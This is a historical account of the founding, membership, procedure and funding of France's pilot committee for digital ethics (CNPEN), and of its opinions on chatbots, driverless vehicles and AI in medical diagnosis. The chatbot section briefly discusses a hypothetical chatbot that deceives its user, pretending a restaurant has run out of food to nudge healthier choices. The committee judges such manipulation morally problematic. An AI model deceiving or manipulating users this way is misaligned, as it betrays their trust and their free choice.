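# The founding and mandate of France's pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN), 2018–2019

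## Why France wanted a national committee for digital ethics

The Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), or national pilot committee for digital ethics, was a French advisory body that began work in December 2019. It was set up at the Prime Minister's request, under the aegis of the national bioethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE). According to the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022), the committee had 27 members from varied backgrounds, and its tasks were to answer questions referred to it by authorities and to monitor the field to inform public debate. Its answers, called opinions (*avis*), were not binding. The committee was called a "pilot" because it was an experiment, meant to prepare the way for a permanent body similar to the CCNE.

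Between 2010 and early 2019, research bodies, the data protection authority, a member of parliament and the CCNE took positions on who in France should handle the ethics of digital technology. They disagreed about whether the work suited a single committee and, if it did, whether France needed a new one.

### The CCNE and the limits of its remit

France set up the CCNE in 1983, on President François Mitterrand's initiative, becoming the first country with a national ethics committee for the life sciences and health. The committee had forty members when its president, the immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy, appeared before deputies in January 2019. About a third were doctors and researchers. The rest included many lawyers, some philosophers, one health economist and, as Delfraissy conceded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2019), only a very small contingent from civil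 society.

Under a law of 6 August 2004, the CCNE gives opinions on the ethical problems and questions of society that arise from advances in biology, medicine and health. Only certain authorities may refer a question to it (a *saisine*), but it may also take up a subject on its own initiative. Since 2011 it has also had to organise public consultations, the *États généraux de la bioéthique*, before any reform of the bioethics law. Its remit covered digital technology where it touched health, as with software that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis, but not driverless cars or autonomous weapons. The CCNE's *Contribution du Comité consultatif national d'éthique à la révision de la loi* (2018), better known as Opinion 129, suggested extending the remit to advances in any other field, but only for their consequences for health.

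Dauchet (2014), in *Les informaticiens et l'éthique du numérique*, described scientific ethics committees as independent advisory bodies that make recommendations and work in advance, through reflection and raising awareness. He distinguished ethics, which concerns the purpose of knowledge and how its use affects humanity, from codes of conduct, which concern how a profession does its work. Other bodies handle individual cases and certify that research projects meet ethical standards.

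Delfraissy similarly told the deputies that it was not for the CCNE to say what good and evil are. Its members set out the questions a subject raises, listen to the arguments on each side, and then take a position or decline to. They need not agree. In 2018, two of the forty members signed a dissenting position on opening assisted reproduction to single women and couples of women. The legislature receives a set of arguments and remains free to ignore them.

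### Who already dealt with digital ethics

In 2010 two public research bodies, the CNRS (the national centre for scientific research) and Inria (the national institute for digital science), began parallel studies of digital ethics. Joseph Mariani coordinated the CNRS study and Claude Kirchner the Inria study. Both studies concluded that digital technology should follow a path inspired by France's approach to the life sciences. The two bodies pooled their efforts within Allistene, the alliance of French public research organisations in computing, rather than each creating a committee. This led at the end of 2012 to CERNA, a commission on the ethics of digital research.

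CERNA had 19 members, half of them technologists and half from law, philosophy and sociology, with one representative each from the CCNE and the data protection authority. It took the viewpoint of research. Dauchet, its first president, explained that it left out the uses of technology because the field was too vast. It would not consider, for example, whether Facebook was a good thing or how people ought to use it. Its first projects dealt with robotics, the changing notion of anonymity and the use of digital data in research.

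Dauchet looked back on those years in a chapter of Germain, Kirchner and Tessier's *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), a collection by members of the pilot committee. He wrote that CERNA had copied its mission from the CCNE and at first struggled badly to produce opinions. The subjects had a smaller audience than they have now, and their outlines were harder to grasp. Even later, digital questions did not divide people into settled camps for and against. CERNA later published reports on research in robotics and in machine learning, and on digital sovereignty. Its restriction to research was a bigger problem, because innovations passed from the laboratory into daily life too quickly for the commission to stay inside the academic world. It therefore held about a dozen themed public days, which drew a thousand participants from companies, government, associations and the press as well as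 universities.

Dauchet concluded from this that democratic debate on digital technology needed a coordinating body as visible and legitimate as the CCNE was for the life sciences. He had a stake in this view, since he had presided over CERNA for six years and many of its members later sat on the pilot committee. But he had given one of his reasons in 2014, well before the pilot committee existed. He warned then that if computer scientists alone claimed to say what was ethical in the use of big data, the public would rightly suspect them of setting themselves up as "high priests" of information processing.

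The other body in the field was the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which parliament had charged in the Digital Republic Act of 2016 with leading reflection on the ethical and social questions that digital technologies raise. For 2017 the CNIL chose algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) as its subject and invited anyone willing to hold a debate and send in the results. Sixty partners, including an insurance federation, trade unions and an education league, organised 45 events between March and October, with about 3,000 participants. Thirty-seven ordinary citizens also gave their views at a day of discussion in Montpellier, where they worked through case studies on medicine, recruitment, personalisation and education.

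Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017), in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?*, drew the results together for the CNIL in December 2017. They proposed two founding principles. One was loyalty, by which an algorithm should not betray the interests of its users, whether as individuals or as a community. The other was vigilance, a duty on everyone in the chain from designer to user to keep questioning systems whose behaviour can change. Six recommendations followed:

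- ethics training for everyone involved, from designers to citizens
- algorithmic systems that people can understand
- design that serves human freedom
- a national platform for auditing algorithms
- more research on ethical AI
- a stronger ethics function inside companies

The list did not include a national ethics committee, which fitted the CNIL's view. Its president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, wrote in the preface that many people had questioned the CNIL's new role, and that the agency could not claim a monopoly on digital ethics. She did not think a committee should have one either, because she did not see digital technology as a sector that could be left to a few members, however competent. Demiaux and Si Abdallah argued that no single committee could have all the expertise needed to judge algorithms in health, education, marketing, culture and security.

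### The Villani proposal

Three months later, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) recommended the opposite. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, for a national AI strategy, and Villani worked on it from September 2017 to March 2018. The report dealt mostly with data, research, jobs and ecology, but one of its six parts was about ethics. That part ends with the call for a committee, which appears in the web edition as AI for Humanity's *Specific Governance of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*.

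Villani first noted that many people were already working on the subject. He praised the CNIL's report and pointed out that the large private AI companies were creating ethics think tanks around their own technology so they could take a position in the global debate. He argued that ethics had become so important that France needed a national advisory committee for digital technology and AI within an institutional framework.

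The new committee would be modelled on the CCNE but separate from it. Where their fields overlapped, the two could study a question together and issue a joint opinion. Villani's examples were transhumanism, biohacking and the use of AI on health data. The French text also allowed the committees to share one or a few members and advised against strict rules on composition.

He gave the committee a public function as well as an expert one. It would coordinate an accessible, structured public debate within a legal framework, which partly addresses the CNIL's worry about confining the discussion to a small circle. Its members would have to reason about short-term industrial and economic questions, in contact with the ethics committees of particular sectors, and also be able to step back and think about the long term.

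Villani expected such a body to be highly expert and independent of special interests. Researchers and companies could then use its opinions to guide their technological choices. He cited Germany's recently created ethics commission on driverless cars, which had published its first report in August 2017. Villani thought its recommendations could serve as benchmarks for resolving ethical dilemmas, and so as guidelines for programming the vehicles. The committee he had in mind would have a wider scope than the German one, covering a whole technology.

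The last of its tasks was to advise the state on the state's own choices, including the use of AI for domestic surveillance and France's international position on autonomous weapons. The existing CCNE could not give an opinion on either subject, because neither had any connection with biology or medicine.

### Three options in 2018

After the Villani report, the government could widen the CCNE, rely on the CNIL, or create a new body. The case for the CNIL was that it had a legal duty to lead reflection on digital ethics, had applied principles set by parliament for forty years, and had just shown it could run a nationwide debate. Falque-Pierrotin claimed only the role of "focal point" for it.

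The fullest argument for widening the CCNE came from a working group on digital technology in health, which Delfraissy commissioned in spring 2018 with CERNA's help. He also asked the group to contribute to the thinking on the governance of digital ethics that Villani had called for. Its report, the CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018), appeared in November. The group's members feared that a separate committee would cut digital ethics off from health, and would lose expertise and depth in a complex, fast-changing field. They doubted that anyone could regulate digital technology in general without building on what medicine had learned from robots, or from the role of social networks in prevention.

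They proposed instead to turn the CCNE into a single National Ethics Committee and to drop the word "consultative", which they found meaningless. Digital specialists would have equal representation, and the coming bioethics law would widen the committee's remit. The committee could then form working groups suited to each referral, on subjects such as driverless cars, digital tools in education or lethal autonomous weapons, and might later cover the environment too.

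Villani had answered much of this on 7 November, twelve days before the report's date, at a hearing of the parliamentary mission on the revision of the bioethics law (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 62*, 2018). He said that some questions belonged to both AI and bioethics, and that joint referrals and shared members would be enough for those. Others, he added, had nothing to do with biology and called for very different skills. The committee he wanted would consider whether to use a given algorithm in the first place, and would leave checking whether it was well made to others, such as the corps of sworn inspectors his report had suggested. When the mission's rapporteur, Jean-Louis Touraine, asked whether the new committee might also cover other living species and the environment, Villani replied that a committee for all the ethical problems in the world would be ineffective and "diluted".

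He was open to a transitional solution, though, in which the bioethics law could create a new college for AI inside the CCNE. This would pass on the CCNE's knowledge of how an independent ethics committee works and show citizens that the state understood the urgency. In the long run, he still wanted a separate committee.

The CCNE had by then made a similar offer. Its 2018 consultation was the first to include digital technology in health, and Delfraissy had brought digital specialists into the committee. In Opinion 129, adopted on 18 September, the committee accepted Villani's point that the ethical issues of digital technology needed to be considered separately and beyond the field of health. It gave the possible new committee the working name "CCNE-numérique" and offered to provide the framework in which it could start. The two bodies would formalise their relations in the medium term.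 Meanwhile, the CCNE would remain responsible for digital health, working with bodies such as CERNA. As a footnote in the CCNE working group's report acknowledges, the opinion did not take up the idea of a single National Ethics Committee as such. However, it left room to consider later a committee able to deal with questions of every kind.

The offer advanced the proposal, until then only a page in a report, by putting an experienced institution behind it. It also helped the CCNE's standing. In *La bioéthique de demain*, the legal scholars Bourdaire-Mignot and Gründler (2018) listed the offer among several ways the committee was seeking a stronger role, along with a wider range of referrals and the task of raising ethical alerts. They remarked that the CCNE was very, perhaps too, conscious of its own competence.

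Delfraissy sounded less sure when he appeared before the deputies on 15 January 2019 for the renewal of his mandate. He called the plan a compromise in which the CCNE would help to build a digital ethics committee and host it for a time before deciding what came next. If the new committee became a permanent part of the CCNE, the CCNE would take on subjects outside health. If every field received its own committee, there could be calls for one on the environment too. According to the Assemblée nationale record, the members were very divided between a series of specialised committees and a single structure, and Delfraissy admitted that he did not yet know which was right. Their main reservation was that the CCNE's subjects all concerned human beings and the protection of the most vulnerable, which were not in the foreground of digital questions.

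Villani and Delfraissy thus agreed that the new committee should start inside the CCNE, but they had different ideas about what should follow. Villani saw this period as preparation for a separate committee, so in his view it would succeed only if the new body eventually left, which did not happen until the decree of May 2024. Delfraissy had promised only to host the committee, with a decision about its future to come later. The Prime Minister's letter of July 2019 started the experiment on that basis, without waiting for the bioethics law.

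## The Prime Minister's letter and the design of the committee

Édouard Philippe addressed his letter of 15 July 2019 to Jean-François Delfraissy as president of the CCNE. According to the CNPEN's second opinion, *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), the letter asked him to run a *démarche pilote*, or pilot scheme, on the ethics of digital technology and AI. The CNPEN did not yet exist, so the Prime Minister put the head of a bioethics committee in charge of a scheme that went well beyond the life sciences.

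### The three tasks

The pilot committee's opinions on driverless vehicles and medical diagnosis both respond to the letter, but neither includes it as an annex. Its wording comes from extracts, most of them in the CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2019-2020* (2021). A press release by CCNE and CNPEN (2023) dates the letter 19 July, but the opinion it announced, *Diagnostic Médical et Intelligence Artificielle* (CCNE and CNPEN, 2022), gives 15 July.

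The extracts list three general tasks. The first was to submit contributions on the ethical issues raised by advances in digital "sciences, technologies, uses and innovations", and by their effects on every part of society, from business to education. This task closely follows the wording of the law on the CCNE. It also covers the uses of technology, which CERNA had left out.

The second task was to help raise awareness of these issues and train people in them. In its December 2019 announcement, reprinted by the CNPEN, the CCNE interpreted this broadly as helping individuals, companies, administrations and institutions make decisions. The pilot committee's plans for 2021 and 2022, published in the CCNE's activity report, included a book, a public conference on 11 June 2021 about digital technology and the pandemic, cooperation with the regional ethics forums that already worked with the CCNE,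 and teaching for young people. The book came out in February 2022.

The third task was to help put in place what the committee needed to become permanent (*pérennisation*). Philippe also named three subjects for the first opinions: conversational agents, driverless vehicles, and AI in medical diagnosis.

It was less clear how far the government had committed itself to a permanent committee. The extract on *pérennisation* reads as if the committee would last, but the announcement was more guarded. According to the announcement, the pilot committee would report on its activities to the president of the CCNE in early 2021, and the CCNE would then make recommendations on a "possible" permanent committee. The announcement also quoted another statement of the pilot's purpose, which was partly to work out how France should organise debate on digital ethics.

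Members of the pilot committee took a stronger view. *The French National Committee for Digital Ethics* (2020), a presentation of the committee published that February, says the pilot would recommend how to form a permanent body. Two years later, Germain and colleagues wrote that the Prime Minister had given the committee the goal of prefiguring a national committee for digital technology similar to the CCNE. The announcement would have allowed the CCNE to conclude that no such committee was needed, but Germain and colleagues' account left much less room for that conclusion.

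### From the letter to the first meeting

Delfraissy set up the committee in less than five months. The CCNE announced it on 2 December 2019, presenting it as part of the national AI strategy and as a response to both the Villani report and the CCNE's Opinion 129. The committee held its first plenary meeting two days later.

Claude Kirchner, an emeritus research director at Inria, led the pilot committee with the title of director. He had coordinated Inria's study of digital ethics in 2010, and his biography on the CNPEN page also lists the presidencies of CERNA and of Inria's internal ethics committee. Delfraissy, the only president in the arrangement, also sat on the pilot committee as a member.

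The announcement listed the bodies the committee would work with, including the CNIL, the CNRS, the academies of science and technology, and the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy. This arrangement sidestepped the dispute of 2017 and 2018 over who should be responsible for digital ethics. The CNIL kept its legal duty to lead reflection on digital ethics, and one of its senior officials, Gwendal Le Grand, joined the pilot committee.

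### The members and who chose them

The CCNE had announced about 30 members for the committee, which ended up with 27. Five of them also sat on the CCNE: Delfraissy, Kirchner, the speech-technology researcher Gilles Adda, the doctor Laure Coulombel and the senior administrative judge Caroline Martin.

According to the biographies the CNPEN later published, nine of its members were researchers in computer science, AI or robotics, the largest group but not a majority. CERNA, by comparison, had drawn half its members from technology. Four CNPEN members were academic lawyers. Coulombel and Delfraissy were doctors, and Emmanuel Hirsch was a professor of medical ethics. The others included a physicist and philosopher, an economist, a historian working for the armed forces ministry, a member of parliament and the head of a science centre in Grenoble.

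A few members came from companies. Jérôme Perrin was scientific director of the Renault group, and Tristan Nitot had co-founded Mozilla Europe and run the search engine Qwant. David Gruson directed the health programme of the Jouve group, a firm specialising in digital transformation. Perrin and Gruson brought practical knowledge of two of the Prime Minister's three subjects, vehicles and health, but their employers also had an interest in those subjects. CCNE members declare such interests publicly to the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique, a public authority that checks them and oversees integrity in public office. The CCNE described this check for its own members but mentioned nothing similar for members of the pilot committee.

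It is also unclear who appointed the 27 members. The CCNE wrote in the same activity report that they "ont été nommées" (were appointed), without saying by whom. Two other statements suggest that it was Delfraissy. According to the announcement, the Prime Minister instructed the CCNE to form the committee. Delfraissy wrote in his foreword to the book edited by Germain and colleagues that he had been able to create it quickly with help from the national research community, "in particular" Inria. Most probably, then, he chose the members himself after taking advice, and Inria, where Kirchner had made his career, had considerable influence.

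This was an unusual way to fill an ethics committee. Several outside authorities appoint the CCNE's 39 members in fixed categories: five chosen by the President of the Republic from the main philosophical and spiritual traditions, 19 chosen for their competence and interest in ethics, and 15 from research. The CCNE considers its members independent because they do not have to answer for their positions to the authorities that proposed them. The pilot committee had no such categories and no published appointing authority. Its permanent successor has a formal procedure. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2025) shows that the Prime Minister named the members by decree.

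Informal selection let Delfraissy pick people for the work at hand without waiting for half a dozen institutions to send in names. But the balance of the committee depended on the judgement of very few people, and an outsider could not check how they had made their choices.

### How it worked

The pilot committee copied most of its procedure from the CCNE. An authority could refer a question to the committee, or the committee could take one up itself. It then formed a working group, which could include outsiders, to hear witnesses and write a draft. The full committee met monthly to debate the drafts. According to the CNPEN's one-page note on its procedure, the committee could also publish statements and short "watch bulletins" on more limited or urgent matters, and consult the public through open days or calls for contributions.

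The group on driverless vehicles, for example, started in December 2019, brought in two people from outside the committee, and interviewed interested parties. It kept in regular contact with the government's mission on automated road transport, and someone from the ecology ministry who was attached to that mission took part in the group. The members of the full committee who were present unanimously adopted the group's text.

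The pilot committee differed from the CCNE in two ways. The CCNE has a technical section of twelve members, which decides whether a question falls within its remit and whether a draft is ready for the full committee. The pilot committee had only a bureau that helped the director prepare decisions. Its published note also contained no list of who could refer questions to it. The CCNE's list covers the President of the Republic, the presidents of the two houses of parliament, members of the government and certain public institutions and foundations.

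The committee used both ways of starting work within months. France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, and a week later the committee decided on its own initiative to examine the use of digital tools in the health crisis. It published its first bulletin on 7 April. On 30 April the health minister, Olivier Véran, and the junior minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, asked the committee about the tools planned for the end of lockdown, such as contact-tracing apps. It answered on 14 May.

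The committee adopted rules of procedure only in November 2020, almost a year after its first meeting. Until then, it relied on the example of the CCNE and the habits of the five members who belonged to both committees. The speed of its work in spring 2020 suggests that this was enough to get texts written. But rules matter more when members disagree or when someone questions a member's interests, and the committee had no written rules for either case.

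The CCNE did not, however, treat the pilot committee as one of its own working groups. The pilot committee's plenary adopted the opinion on driverless vehicles under the committee's own name and number. The two bodies prepared an opinion on medical diagnosis together but voted on it separately, the pilot committee on 23 November 2022 and the CCNE the following day. The text is both Opinion 4 of the CNPEN and Opinion 141 of the CCNE. Villani had proposed much the same arrangement for two separate committees.

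### Offices, money and staff

The pilot committee was much less independent in its resources. It had two offices within the CCNE's premises at 66 rue de Bellechasse in Paris, in a building run by the Prime Minister's services. It relied on the CCNE's administrative team of eight people, including a treasurer and a documentalist, and published on the CCNE's website. Its money came from the CCNE's allocation. In the 2020 figures, the CCNE earmarked €150,000 for the pilot committee under running costs, compared with about €984,000 for its own staff and running costs. The pilot committee had no budget line for staff.

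The committee's only dedicated employee was a full-time drafter, whom Inria provided on a fixed-term contract from June 2020 to December 2021. Before the drafter arrived, the committee had published its first bulletin, a statement on contact tracing and its answer to the ministers. The volunteer members had done this alongside their jobs, with whatever help the CCNE's team could spare while the pandemic kept it busy too.

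In *The French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics*, a set of slides for a November 2020 meeting of European ethics councils, Kirchner (2020) called the first months' work "huge and dense". He judged its impact good but added that it "can (should!) be better". He was describing his own committee and gave no measure of impact. The committee had a duty to raise public awareness, but weak communication was a handicap. According to the plans for 2021 and 2022, its communication needed to grow significantly, and it still had to create a website and accounts on Twitter and LinkedIn.

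### A committee created by letter

The CCNE rests on a presidential decree of 1983, a law of 1994 and several later texts, which CCNE (2022) lists as its founding documents. The only information on that page about the pilot committee is that the CCNE has hosted it since December 2019. The pilot committee originated in the Prime Minister's letter to Delfraissy, which gave him a mission but, unlike the CCNE's founding texts, did not set how long members would serve, how they would be replaced or what funding the committee could expect.

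Villani had proposed a firmer arrangement, a separate committee within an institutional framework. In November 2018 he accepted a compromise, a college for AI inside the CCNE, which would still have had a basis in the bioethics law. The government adopted the idea of starting inside the CCNE but did not give the committee a basis in that law.

The best argument for creating the pilot committee by letter was speed. It first met 142 days after the letter. The bioethics law came only in August 2021, so a committee that waited for it would have missed the whole first phase of the pandemic. A decree would have been quicker than a law, but the permanent committee's history suggests that it could also have been slow. The government created that committee by decree in May 2024, and the decree naming its members is dated September 2025, more than fifteen months later.

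The CCNE also lent the CNPEN its reputation. In April 2020 two members of the government put an urgent and politically sensitive question to the CNPEN, which was less than five months old. A new and separate body would have had no offices, staff, past opinions or record of giving independent advice to governments, though they might still have consulted it, since contact tracing was plainly a digital question and they needed an answer. The February 2020 presentation made this case for the arrangement, under which the two committees would share skills, know-how and means and were expected to learn from each other. The presentation also left open how France might one day organise ethical thinking across health, digital technology and the environment.

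This choice made the committee dependent on the CCNE, and on its president in particular. On 11 March 2020, at the request of the President of the Republic, Delfraissy became chair of the scientific council that advised the government on Covid-19. He handed the presidency of the CCNE to its vice-president, Karine Lefeuvre, until July, and so was away from that post during the pilot committee's busiest months. Philippe, who had entrusted the pilot scheme to him as CCNE president, left office that July. The committee survived both changes through the goodwill of its host and its members, although no text obliged the next government to keep it.

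The CCNE's legal remit did not extend to driverless cars, yet it sponsored opinions about them. This probably made little practical difference, since the opinions were not binding, though it meant that the CCNE could lend the pilot committee its name and experience but not a legal mandate on digital technology in general.

The bioethics law of 2 August 2021 did not settle the matter. A timeline in the CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024* records that the law widened the CCNE's field and membership, with no mention of digital technology. The pilot committee stayed under the CCNE's aegis after the law. In the manifesto at the end of their 2022 book, its members called for a permanent national committee as a matter of urgency and described its independence as essential. The government created one by a separate decree in 2024, and the CCNE welcomed it as a new and independent institution in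 a press release of 27 May 2024.

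## The three first subjects and what came of them

The pilot committee set up working groups in December 2019 and January 2020 on the Prime Minister's three subjects: conversational agents, driverless vehicles and medical diagnosis. The announcement of 2 December 2019, which the CNPEN later reprinted, gave a few lines of questions on each subject but did not explain why the government had chosen them. But people already used these technologies or companies were testing them, so the groups could question those who made and ran them.

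### Conversational agents

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that communicates with its users in ordinary language, by speech or text. The announcement covered those in telephones, online services and smart speakers. The committee was to consider how openly companies handled the data these agents collected, how to balance respect for individuals against convenience, and whether the agents might use strategies to influence people.

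The working group drew on CERNA's research on the subject, which had continued until 2019. It interviewed a professor of medicine, a sociologist and three people from Easyrecrue, a recruitment company. In July 2020 it opened a public call for contributions, which ran until 31 October. The questionnaire covered twenty topics, most of them with an example. The questions included whether a chatbot may lie to its user and whether a chatbot should tell anyone if it is insulted.

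About a hundred individuals and institutions replied. The committee spent three working sessions going through their answers rather than counting them. This was reasonable, since the respondents had selected themselves, and their replies were more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of French public opinion. On insults, some thought abusing a chatbot was no worse than abusing a refrigerator. Others thought it degraded the person doing it, and that the habit could carry over to conversations with people. The committee leaned towards the second view. It recommended that manufacturers plan how a chatbot should respond to insults, and that the chatbot should neither insult the user back nor report the user to an authority.

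The CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) moved the emphasis from data to language. Data protection law already covered part of the original question, and the CNIL had published a white paper on voice assistants in September 2020. The committee put its discussion of consent to data processing in an annex and concentrated on people's tendency to attribute thoughts, feelings and intentions to anything that speaks. It found that telling users they are talking to a machine helps, but that some still become emotionally involved.

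The committee adopted the opinion on 15 September 2021 and published it on 9 November. It contains 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. According to the CNPEN's press release, *Agents conversationnels* (2021), the recommendations are for public authorities and the design principles are for industry, but most of the recommendations also place duties on manufacturers or developers.

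The committee answered the 2019 question about influence in one of these recommendations. A chatbot can "nudge" its users, which means steering them towards a choice without removing the other options. The committee imagined a chatbot that refuses to order fast food because the user has not exercised enough, and asked whether it could pretend that the restaurant had run out. It considered manipulation morally problematic even when useful. It therefore recommended that manufacturers who design a chatbot to influence behaviour tell users so, obtain their consent and let them withdraw it at any time. The recommendation relies on free and informed consent but does not settle whether such consent still makes sense when a chatbot nudges people, which the committee had asked in its own questionnaire.

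The committee also went well beyond its brief when it took up "deadbots", chatbots that imitate the way a dead person spoke or wrote. Unlike a photograph or a recording, a deadbot can produce sentences that the person never said. The opinion describes a young Canadian who used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. It also describes a Japanese robot that wore a mask of the dead person's face and ran for only 49 days, the traditional mourning period. The committee wanted parliament to legislate after a wide public debate, but did not ask for a ban. It proposed rules on the dead person's consent, the reuse of their data, and the deadbot's name, vocabulary and operating time.

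The committee was less conclusive on transparency. Under one design principle, a chatbot should be able to save parts of its conversations as evidence or for security. The committee acknowledged that this conflicts with protecting personal data, and did not decide how much of a conversation to keep.

When the opinion appeared in 2021, most chatbots still followed strategies that their developers had fixed in advance, but the committee recognised transformers, the neural networks behind GPT-3, as a turning point. It called for research on transformer-based chatbots more than a year before ChatGPT made them familiar to the public. It expected its conclusions to become outdated and wanted the work to continue over the next three to five years. The committee later returned to the subject in an opinion on generative AI.

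The opinion's practical effect is harder to establish. The committee recommended, for example, that anyone talking to a chatbot should know that it is a machine. California had required this of chatbots used to sell things or persuade voters since July 2019, and the European Commission had proposed a similar requirement for the European Union in April 2021. If companies now tell their users this, the French opinion is unlikely to be the main reason.

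### Driverless vehicles

The referral on driverless vehicles raised the tension between automation and human control, and the question of how the manufacturer, the insurer and the user should share responsibility. The Prime Minister also wanted the committee to coordinate with Anne-Marie Idrac, who was in charge of the government's national strategy for such vehicles.

Idrac's mission was to promote the technology. The ecology ministry's transport directorate (DGITM) told the committee's working group that the national strategy for automated road transport aimed to make France the preferred place in Europe to deploy automated road services from 2022 (*Présentation de la stratégie nationale de développement de la mobilité routière automatisée*, 2021). The strategy's guiding principles were safety, gradual progress and "acceptability". An ethics committee working closely with this mission could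 easily have ended up helping to win public acceptance of the technology.

The choice of witnesses increased that risk. The group heard people from ten organisations, including the carmakers PSA and Renault, transport operators and equipment makers, the metropolitan authorities of Lyon and Rouen, and the transport directorate itself. It did not hear from any association of road users or accident victims, or from an insurer, although the referral named insurers among those sharing responsibility.

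The opinion was nevertheless quite critical of the technology's promises. The CNPEN adopted it on 7 April 2021, with 19 recommendations, and published it on 20 May. The committee began by objecting to the term "autonomous vehicle". In robotics, a machine is autonomous if it performs its programmed tasks without human intervention, whereas human autonomy means the ability to set one's own goals and choose one's actions freely. The committee feared the word would lead people to think that a car acts on its own initiative, or that its users bear no responsibility. It recommended that regulations use "vehicle with automated driving" instead. It also objected to "delegation of driving", the expression in French law, because people delegate decisions to other people, not to machines.

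This had no immediate effect on the law. On 14 April, a week after the committee's vote and before publication, the government issued an ordinance on criminal liability that used the phrase "véhicule à délégation de conduite" (vehicle with delegated driving) in its title.

The committee then went through the usual reasons for developing such vehicles:

- **Safety.** Supporters expect fewer accidents because automation removes human error. But most planned deployments were on public transport, in reserved areas or at low speeds, where accidents are already rare. The committee wanted manufacturers to run realistic simulations and trials on a representative scale before anyone could judge the benefit.
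- **Energy.** Smoother driving and better traffic flow might cut consumption by 9% on average. The sensors and computers on board might raise it by between 3% and 20%, and that did not include the energy used by communication networks. Private cars might also drive around empty if this cost less than parking.
- **Access.** Automated vehicles could help people who cannot drive, but some of them would still need someone to help them in and out or to travel with them. Remote areas would benefit only if the state paid for the necessary infrastructure.

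These doubts are the most valuable part of the opinion. The German commission that Villani had cited had already set out twenty ethical rules, and a group of experts appointed by the European Commission had made twenty recommendations in 2020, so the French committee had little to add on accidents or data protection. It contributed more by asking whether France needed the vehicles at all and by recommending that residents have a say before the vehicles arrive in their area.

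The committee accepted that no human would control an automated vehicle throughout a journey. Human control would mainly mean choosing when to use the automated mode and being able to intervene. Owners of private vehicles should always be able to choose manual driving. For shared vehicles and public transport, a remote operator should be able to take over at any time, "within the constraints of feasibility". That qualification is important because, as the committee explained, an operator watching several vehicles may lose concentration during long quiet periods, or face several incidents at once without having followed how they developed. The committee did not say how many vehicles one person could safely supervise.

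The committee also discussed whom a vehicle should hit if an accident is unavoidable, but made no recommendation. It regarded this dilemma as a thought experiment about human moral choices. A vehicle is not a moral agent, because it follows rules that its designers set in advance, and it does so with uncertain information and very little time. Someone must still write those rules, and the committee listed several possibilities, including explicit rules in legislation, a random choice, and software that does not treat the dilemma as a special case.

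Liability, the other main issue in the referral, appears only in an annex, not in the 19 recommendations. The annex explains the ordinance of 14 April, so the committee must have updated the annex after the vote. Under the ordinance, the manufacturer is presumed criminally responsible while the automated system is on and working within its conditions of use. The driver becomes responsible after choosing to take back control, failing to do so by the end of the transition period, or ignoring police instructions.

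Compensation for victims remained unsettled. The annex suggests the owner's insurer would probably pay the victim first, then claim against whoever was at fault, such as the carmaker, the software operator or the body in charge of the infrastructure. This suggestion is sensible but tentative, although the government had asked about the issue directly.

On 3 June 2021, two weeks after publication, the ministry responsible for the policy heard a presentation of the opinion at a seminar on acceptability, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Compte rendu du séminaire d’acceptabilité du 03 juin 2021* (2021). Members of the working group also debated the opinion with the public at a conference that December. The programme appears in IMT's *Conference Autonomous vehicles*.

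### AI in medical diagnosis

The medical referral began with the tension between a decision proposed by an algorithm and "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*). In French debates on digital health, the term means that people supervise the use of digital tools in care and that patients can have a person explain what the tools have done. The government also wanted to know what risks arise when someone does not follow an algorithm's "advice". It asked the committee to promote transparency and explainability so that health professionals and patients could understand how the algorithms worked.

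The use of artificial intelligence in medical diagnosis also fell within the CCNE's legal remit. By July 2020 the referral had become more precise, and the two committees were working on it together. In *Medical Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they explained that the subject concerned both bioethics and digital ethics. Separate opinions would also have risked giving doctors and ministers conflicting advice.

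The committees limited the opinion to systems that help practitioners make a diagnosis. It deals with prognosis, prevention and treatment only where they form part of a diagnosis. They also decided that their first ethical task was to separate what such systems could do from what their makers promised. They gave the example of Watson Health, a programme that IBM announced in 2015 with the promise of unprecedented help with diagnosis. It did not achieve its goals, and IBM sold it in 2022. The committees found better results in medical imaging, where AI was already useful.

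The two committees published the text on 10 January 2023, with 16 recommendations and 7 points of vigilance. On human guarantee, they said people should exercise control at every key stage, from the design of a system to its use with patients. They also wanted doctors to receive results they could interpret clinically, so a bare probability of disease would not be enough if the doctor could not relate it to the patient's condition.

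The committees also recommended that manufacturers prove, through a further evaluation, that their systems benefit patients. The conformity check that allows a system onto the market is meant to ensure that it is not dangerous. Proof of benefit is a demanding standard, because a system can be safe and technically accurate without improving anyone's treatment.

The points of vigilance covered the health system as well as the software. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported the warning that AI could help with medical staff shortages but could not replace medical teams. The committees also worried that supplementary health insurers might use such systems to choose whom they cover. They proposed a national consultation on making the technology affordable, including whether the annual social security budget should pay for it.

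The CCNE and CNPEN gave a general answer on the risk of ignoring an algorithm. The systems produce probabilities and make mistakes, so doctors must be able to distance themselves from the results. But the committees wrote in their press release that it would also be unethical to deprive patients of the benefits. A doctor may miss a cancer by rejecting a correct warning, or order needless treatment by accepting a false alarm. The pressing question for that doctor is who would be held responsible, but the liability regime takes up less than one of the opinion's roughly fifty pages.

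### Later than planned

The three opinions took between 22 and 42 months from the letter of 15 July 2019:

| Subject | Adopted | Published | Months from letter to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | 7 April 2021 | 20 May 2021 | 22 |
| Conversational agents | 15 September 2021 | 9 November 2021 | 28 |
| Medical diagnosis | 23 and 24 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 42 |

Publication took less than two months in each case, so almost all of the time went into setting up the committee and preparing the texts.

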